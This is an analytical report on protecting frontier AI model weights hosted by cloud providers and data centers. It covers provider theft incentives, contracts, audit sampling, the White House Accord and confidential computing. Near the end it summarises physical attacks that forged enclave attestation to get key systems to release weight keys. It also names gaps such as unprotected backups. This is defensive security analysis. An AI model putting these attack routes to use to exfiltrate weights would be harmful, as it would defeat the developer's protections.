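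The controls that Anthropic has described in most detail were designed for attackers other than a data center provider or its staff. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, which slows theft because the files are so large. It also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. Someone at a provider who read the weights out of a machine's memory might not need Anthropic's approval or the network, because they could carry the weights out on a disk. A guard who checks bags could find the disk, unless the guard's employer had arranged its removal.

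It seems plausible that a determined provider could take the weights, but nobody has publicly shown that one could. Anthropic and its providers know much more about their defenses than Habryka did, and they have good reasons not to publish the details. An outsider therefore has little basis for judging the risk except the provider's motives.

### Would it want to?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. They have the computers to run a stolen model and the engineers to learn from it. A provider could hardly sell a stolen Claude as its own product, but it could study the model's structure or use it privately to improve its own models.

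But a provider caught stealing from one customer would give every other customer a reason to leave. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, said such a theft would almost certainly be a felony and would do Microsoft permanent damage. He saw about zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. Habryka replied that executives under pressure sometimes commit crimes, as when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

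Habryka also sketched a case in which theft could be profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, stealing Claude's weights makes Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value (0.1 × 30%), so the theft is worthwhile if getting caught would cost the company less than 30% of its value (3% ÷ 0.1).

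The chance of getting caught is probably higher than 10%. The theft would need an executive to order it, technicians to open the machines and engineers to use the result. If it took 15 people, and each had a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is 54% (1 − 0.95¹⁵). At those odds, theft pays only if the penalty is below about 5.6% of the company's value, and a cloud provider that had robbed a customer could easily lose more than that.

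The executive would personally risk prison for a gain that mostly goes to shareholders. The law may not deter much by itself, since Linwei Ding was sentenced to less than a year for stealing Google's trade secrets. But Ding hoped to build his own company on what he took, while an executive already has a well-paid job to lose.

All three providers have invested in Anthropic or agreed to, which gives them another reason not to steal its weights. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the stake. If a provider owns 10% of a developer and a theft shifts $10 billion of value from the developer to the provider, the provider loses $1 billion on its shares but still comes out $9 billion ahead. The money a developer pays for computing is probably a stronger restraint, because a developer that discovered a theft would switch providers.

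Habryka guessed there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He gave no calculation for either figure. No attempt has become public since then, but that hardly tests the 6% guess, which implied a 94% chance of a year without one. Outsiders also couldn't distinguish a successful secret theft from no theft.

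A provider's executives therefore seem unlikely to order a theft, though this becomes more likely as models become more valuable. A provider is more likely to fail a developer through neglect. Because it bears only part of the harm if someone else steals the weights, it is tempted, like the data center operators and security firms discussed earlier, to save money on precautions the client can't see. Concern for its reputation does more to deter its executives from theft than to make it vet technicians carefully, since a technician's bribe may never be traced.

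Anthropic relied on the companies that supply human feedback on its models to vet their own workers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page report by Anthropic. About 50,000 people worked on its models through these vendors over nearly a year, and only the vendors had vetted them. In April 2026, contractors at some of the vendors used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos, and had access for about two weeks. This appears to be Anthropic's own account of the Mythos incident described in the previous section. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. No weights were involved, and these vendors don't run data centers, but the incident shows that a quick response is of limited use when the developer learns of a breach late.

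### What developers promise now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, from July, it still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the specific measures may change as long as they stay at least as strong. The policy no longer includes the old standard's detailed criteria, which Anthropic came to regard as too rigid, or the clause on third-party environments. It also doesn't define "insider", so it doesn't settle the argument with Habryka. An Anthropic officer must check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

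The policy's non-binding recommendation to the industry on insiders explicitly covers contractors as well as employees. But the policy says that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, a developer could follow the recommendation without guarding against them. That may be reasonable if the regime includes strong checks on the companies, but a company can comply with rules about dangerous AI and still want a rival's trade secrets.

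Anthropic now describes its actual defenses in reports published every three to six months. According to rud.is's summary, the August report still includes corporate espionage among the threats that the ASL-3 protections should stop, and still excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also warned that its weights are becoming harder to protect as it adds computing from providers whose security is unevenly developed. It listed ten security controls but redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether the caveats concern the providers.

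OpenAI's 2024 essay *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for chips that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded, data centers that ban storage devices and require two people to be present for sensitive work, and audits to assure developers that outside providers protect their property. These measures address Habryka's concern more directly than Anthropic's policy does, but they were proposals for the industry and did not commit OpenAI to keep its weights out of data centers that lack these protections.

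Google runs its Gemini models largely in its own data centers, so it has less need to trust a rival. Its contractors and staff can still be a danger, and Google DeepMind's "Security Level 2+" covers insiders. As a cloud provider, Google also holds Anthropic's weights while competing with Anthropic.

A developer can ask for more in a private contract than it promises in public. Anthropic requires vendors that host its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications. It doesn't publish the contracts, so it is unclear whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft accept the same terms as smaller vendors, or whether Anthropic may inspect their data centers itself. A developer that depends on three companies for most of its computing may not be able to insist on either.

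## What audits, contracts and encryption can establish

A developer that can't inspect a data center can require the provider to sign a contract, rely on an auditor's report, or encrypt the weights so the provider's staff never see them. A contract gives the developer a legal claim if the provider breaks it. An audit shows that certain controls worked when the auditor checked them. Encryption can in principle protect the weights even from a dishonest provider, but only if nobody tampers with the hardware.

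### What a contract can promise

Developers and cloud providers keep most of their contracts private. These are the clauses that would matter most for guards:

| Clause | What it gives the developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Permission to visit the site, read records and interview staff | What happens when no visitor is there |
| Staffing | A minimum number of guards, hours and wages | Whether the guards are alert |
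| Vetting | Background checks of an agreed depth, with repeats | Whether a recruit with a clean record takes a bribe later |
| Notice of breaches | A deadline for reporting them | Breaches the provider hasn't noticed |
| Approval of subcontractors | A veto over the choice of security firm | How the approved firm behaves |
| Termination | A way to remove the weights and leave | Where else to run the model |

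Large cloud providers usually offer customers an auditor's report instead of a visit. This is reasonable, since thousands of customers can't all visit the same data centers, and every visitor is a security risk. But providers can make exceptions. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A frontier developer is a big enough customer to ask for similar rights, but no such law covers it, so it would have to negotiate for them.

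A right to information is also of little use if the client can't use the information, as the Federal Protective Service found when its guard-tracking system failed.

Amazon's public service terms for Nitro, the system that runs its cloud servers, guarantee that Amazon's operators have no access to customers' data, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The guarantee covers every customer, regardless of bargaining power, but customers would struggle to tell whether Amazon was keeping it and have to rely largely on the outside review of the design.

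A contract binds only the companies that sign it. At Ellendale, a vetting clause in a developer's contract with CoreWeave would apply to Securitas only if CoreWeave had put the same clause in its lease with Applied Digital, and Applied Digital had put it in its contract for guards. If each of those two contracts had an 80% chance of containing the full clause, there would be a 64% chance that it applied to the guards. If a developer arrives after CoreWeave has signed a 15-year lease, CoreWeave may be unable to impose new terms on its landlord.

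Even if the clause reached Securitas, the developer ordinarily couldn't sue Securitas for breaking it. The developer would have to claim against CoreWeave, which would claim against Applied Digital, which would claim against Securitas. The companies could let the developer enforce the clause directly, but all of them would have to agree.

### Why damages deter so little

Damages work well when money can replace what the client lost, such as a stolen truck, but no payment can make stolen weights secret again. For weights, the threat of damages is therefore useful mainly if it makes the security firm more careful beforehand, which it probably doesn't do much.

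Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, and better vetting would cut the chance of one from 1% a year to 0.5%. The better vetting is worth $50 million a year to the developer (0.5% × $10 billion). If the contract limits the security firm's liability to $100 million, it saves the firm only $500,000 a year in expected damages. A firm that cares only about its own costs won't spend more than that on better vetting.

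Removing the limit on damages helps only up to the amount the firm can pay before it goes bankrupt. Insurance can raise that amount, but it also gives the firm less reason to be careful unless the insurer checks its precautions. Cloud providers have much more money than security firms, but their standard terms commonly limit damages to about a year's fees. A large developer may be able to negotiate a higher limit.

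The developer also has to prove who was at fault. If 50 data centers hold identical copies of the weights, the developer can't tell from a stolen copy which site it came from. The developer might make small changes to each site's copy to trace leaks, but a thief might erase them by training the model further. If the developer could trace one theft in five, the vetting in the example would save the firm only $100,000 a year. People harmed by a stolen model would usually have no claim under the contract.

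Small, frequent penalties may work better. Suppose the client tests the guards without warning ten times a year and deducts $50,000 for each failure. A firm that raised its guards' success rate from 50% to 80% would avoid three failures and save $150,000 a year, more than it would save by reducing its risk of a $100 million lawsuit. The client can also impose these penalties before anyone has stolen anything, though it needs the right to run the tests.

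### What an auditor examines

Data center companies commonly show their customers a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO 27001 certificate, or both.

An accounting firm writes the SOC 2 report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are required, and the audited company chooses whether to add others, such as confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

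ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To earn a certificate, a company must assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, and regularly check that the controls work. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It gives customers less detail than a SOC 2 report because it doesn't list the auditor's tests.

Both kinds of audit cover physical access, but neither standard sets a number of guards or requires the auditor to try to get past them. The company being audited also decides much of the scope. It writes the system description that a SOC 2 auditor examines, and may leave out its suppliers' controls. A cloud provider's report could therefore exclude the operator of a building it leases. A developer at a site like Ellendale might need separate reports from CoreWeave and Applied Digital, and would have to check that both covered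 the same building and the same months.

Auditors are good at finding missing paperwork. At the Army base where nobody had requested national checks for any of 128 guards, an auditor would have found the problem by reading one guard's full personnel file. In a large workforce where one file in 20 lacked a check, a random sample of 25 files would include at least one such file about 72% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁵).

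Audits are much worse at finding problems that don't show up in the paperwork. The guards at Peach Bottom answered their radio checks, and most of the veterans' hospitals where GAO's investigators carried in blades presumably had accredited police. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may try to do well on whatever the auditor measures instead of improving security. They want audits to test how controls work in practice, but say that reliable tests don't yet exist for many attacks specific to AI.

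The company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Gekker and colleagues suggest rotating auditors, keeping auditing separate from consulting, and letting the government make spot checks. Several of them work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells audits to AI companies, and they acknowledge that the company could profit from their advice. A developer could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring its provider's auditor itself, perhaps sharing the cost with other developers that use the same provider.

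Gekker and colleagues also point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. A resident inspector sees the site on ordinary days as well as on days the company has prepared for. Still, Peach Bottom presumably had resident inspectors in 2007, and they didn't find the guards who slept behind a locked door.

### Five sites out of fifty

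An auditor can't always visit every site. For companies with many similar sites, certification bodies widely use a rule that sets the first sample at the square root of the number of sites and each yearly follow-up at 60% of that, both rounded up. A company with 50 sites would have eight visited in the first audit and five in each follow-up.

If one of the 50 sites has a compromised guard force and the auditor picks five at random, the chance of visiting the compromised one is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. More generally, if k sites are compromised and the auditor visits n, the chance of reaching at least one of them is

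1 − C(50 − k, n) ÷ C(50, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b sites out of a. The table shows the results:

| Compromised sites | 5 visits | 10 visits | 25 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 76% |
| 5 | 42% | 69% | 97% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a widespread failure, such as a security firm that skips background checks everywhere, but a poor way to find one bad site. Every site has a full copy of the weights, so a thief needs only one bad site to steal them.

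A clean audit report should barely change the developer's estimate of the risk that a site is compromised. Suppose the developer has 50 sites and thinks there is a 10% chance that exactly one is compromised and a 90% chance that none is. After clean visits to five sites, the chance that one is compromised is still about 9% (0.09 ÷ 0.99). Even this small drop assumes that auditors always notice the problem when they visit the compromised site. If they notice it only half the time, their chance of finding a compromised site, if there is one, falls from 10% to 5%.

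An auditor who visited five different sites each year would take ten years to cover all 50, but a theft takes far less time. Auditors can do better by focusing on the sites that look riskiest. A developer that kept its most dangerous model at two sites could have an auditor visit both every year.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but those auditors probably won't examine the guards at the companies' data centers. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

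At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

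The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Their controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the auditor assesses whether those controls work. None of the commitments mentions stolen weights, data centers, guards or suppliers. An auditor might look at a supplier that helps run one of these controls, but the wording doesn't require a visit to a place like Ellendale.

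Most of the relevant suppliers have not signed the Accord. Stan reported in *‘This is a start’* (2026) that Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the companies agreed on it, but neither signed it. Google did sign, but the Accord is about companies' own models, so Google's auditor would have no clear duty to check how Google guards Anthropic's weights.

*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the document has no legal force and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already among the companies committed to independent evaluators. The document doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass quite different audits. But the signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could include standards for protecting weights at suppliers' sites.

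### How confidential computing works

Encryption would let a developer rely less on contracts and audits. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and when they are sent over a network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run a large model, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers can't yet handle models of that size. While the model runs, someone with full control of an ordinary server may be able to read the weights in its memory.

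Confidential computing addresses this with an enclave, a protected part of a computer. Other software on the machine can't read the enclave's memory, and the hardware can prove which program is running inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how it would protect a model:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The provider can keep this file in ordinary storage because it is unreadable without the key, which stays in a separate key system.
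2. The provider's machine starts a program in the enclave that can load and run models. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signs a statement containing it. The statement also includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the enclave can read.
3. The key system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
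4. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model. Requests go in and answers come out, but the weights stay inside.

If a technician added code that copied the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the key system would not release the key. A guard who let the technician into the room would therefore not have given away the weights.

The weights also have to reach the AI chips that do most of the calculation. Some of these chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode and can receive encrypted weights. If a chip lacks this mode, the provider can connect it to the processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because the weights travel unencrypted between the enclave and the chip.

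The fingerprint proves which program is running but doesn't show that the program is safe. The developer must still read the source code and confirm that the finished program matches it. A provider that prepares the program alone could hide a function that leaks the weights. The two companies can avoid this by each building the program from the same code and checking that the results are identical. The developer must also stop approving old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could run one and ask for the key.

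### Who holds the key

The protection depends heavily on where the key system runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options:

| Location of the key system | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the cloud provider | Convenient, and may already work with the provider's enclaves | The provider, or a thief who takes over the account, could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights |
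| The developer's own machine | The provider can't change the rules | The developer has to build and protect the system, and connect to it over an outside network |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

The most convenient option offers little protection against Habryka's concern, a provider that wants the weights, because the provider would control both the encrypted file and the key system that can unlock it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key system to be inside the enclave.

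Wherever the key is kept, the developer still needs some guarantees from the provider. The hardware must measure the program correctly, and the signing key it uses to sign those measurements must stay secret, because anyone who stole it could forge them. The provider can also restrict its staff's access to the controls that copy or reconfigure machines.

In many systems, the developer can divide this trust between companies. A cloud provider runs the chip and a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, as the security expert Schneier explained in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Amazon designs and runs Nitro, so a developer that uses it relies on Amazon for both.

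The design covers only the running of a finished model, so an unprotected backup or a copy left over from training would defeat it. A thief could also take the encrypted file and wait for someone to break the encryption. That looks less remote than it did before late 2026, when AI companies reported discoveries affecting cryptography. CNA quotes the US government's assessment that these discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

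### What is in use in 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing, but protecting a frontier model at full scale is harder than renting out an enclave. Gekker and colleagues describe major ongoing projects, by Microsoft with OpenAI and by Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into everyday use for AI models. They see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Operators have to manage keys across many machines and investigate faults without looking inside the enclave, and different manufacturers' proofs don't follow a common standard.

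It isn't clear how many of the data centers that run Claude or ChatGPT already protect the weights this way. Anthropic's deputy security chief argued in the summary of a June 2026 talk that AI could give defenders a permanent advantage over hackers, but that a leak of the weights would reverse it overnight (Clinton, 2026). He presented confidential computing as the way to prevent such a leak.

Gekker and colleagues want to build a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and can do little except run the model. Today's enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A dedicated device would need far fewer components. Firms in the field estimate that making one tamper-resistant enough to withstand attacks by a leading state would take 18 months to four years, and a complete module is probably several years away. The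 module still wouldn't prevent a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

### Attacks by someone in the room

In 2025, several groups of researchers defeated enclaves in Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive equipment and physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, one group recovered keys that the hardware uses to prove what software it is running. The same attack undermined the protected mode on Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the processor's enclave.

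An attacker who can forge this proof could get a key system to release the key to an unprotected machine. The key system would be following its rules, and the developer's records might show nothing unusual.

The manufacturers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel kept to its earlier position, in *TEE.fail* (2025), that these attacks are out of scope, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix. After a related attack, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the weakness, and Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, as SecurityWeek reported.

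AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates against a physical attack that AMD considers outside the scope of its product, but a developer can't count on such updates. It can reasonably expect a fix for a software flaw that an administrator could exploit, such as the one in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, whereas a physical weakness may last as long as the chip.

The two highest security levels in RAND's study of weight security require enclaves that resist physical attack. The affected processors don't meet that requirement by themselves, and their manufacturers have in effect left physical protection to whoever guards the building.

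Confidential computing changes what the guards need to prevent. A technician with the right login might otherwise copy the weights without opening a machine, but with confidential computing an attacker would probably need special equipment and time alone with the hardware. Guards can look for the equipment at the door, make sure nobody works on a server alone, and check that each repair matches an approved request. Tampering with a server would normally mean shutting it down, and the server would need the key again when it restarted, so the developer could help remotely by asking the provider to explain any unexpected restart.

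These precautions work best against an outsider or a single bribed employee. If the provider itself wanted the weights, the developer's best chance of noticing would be to have someone on site whom the provider doesn't employ.
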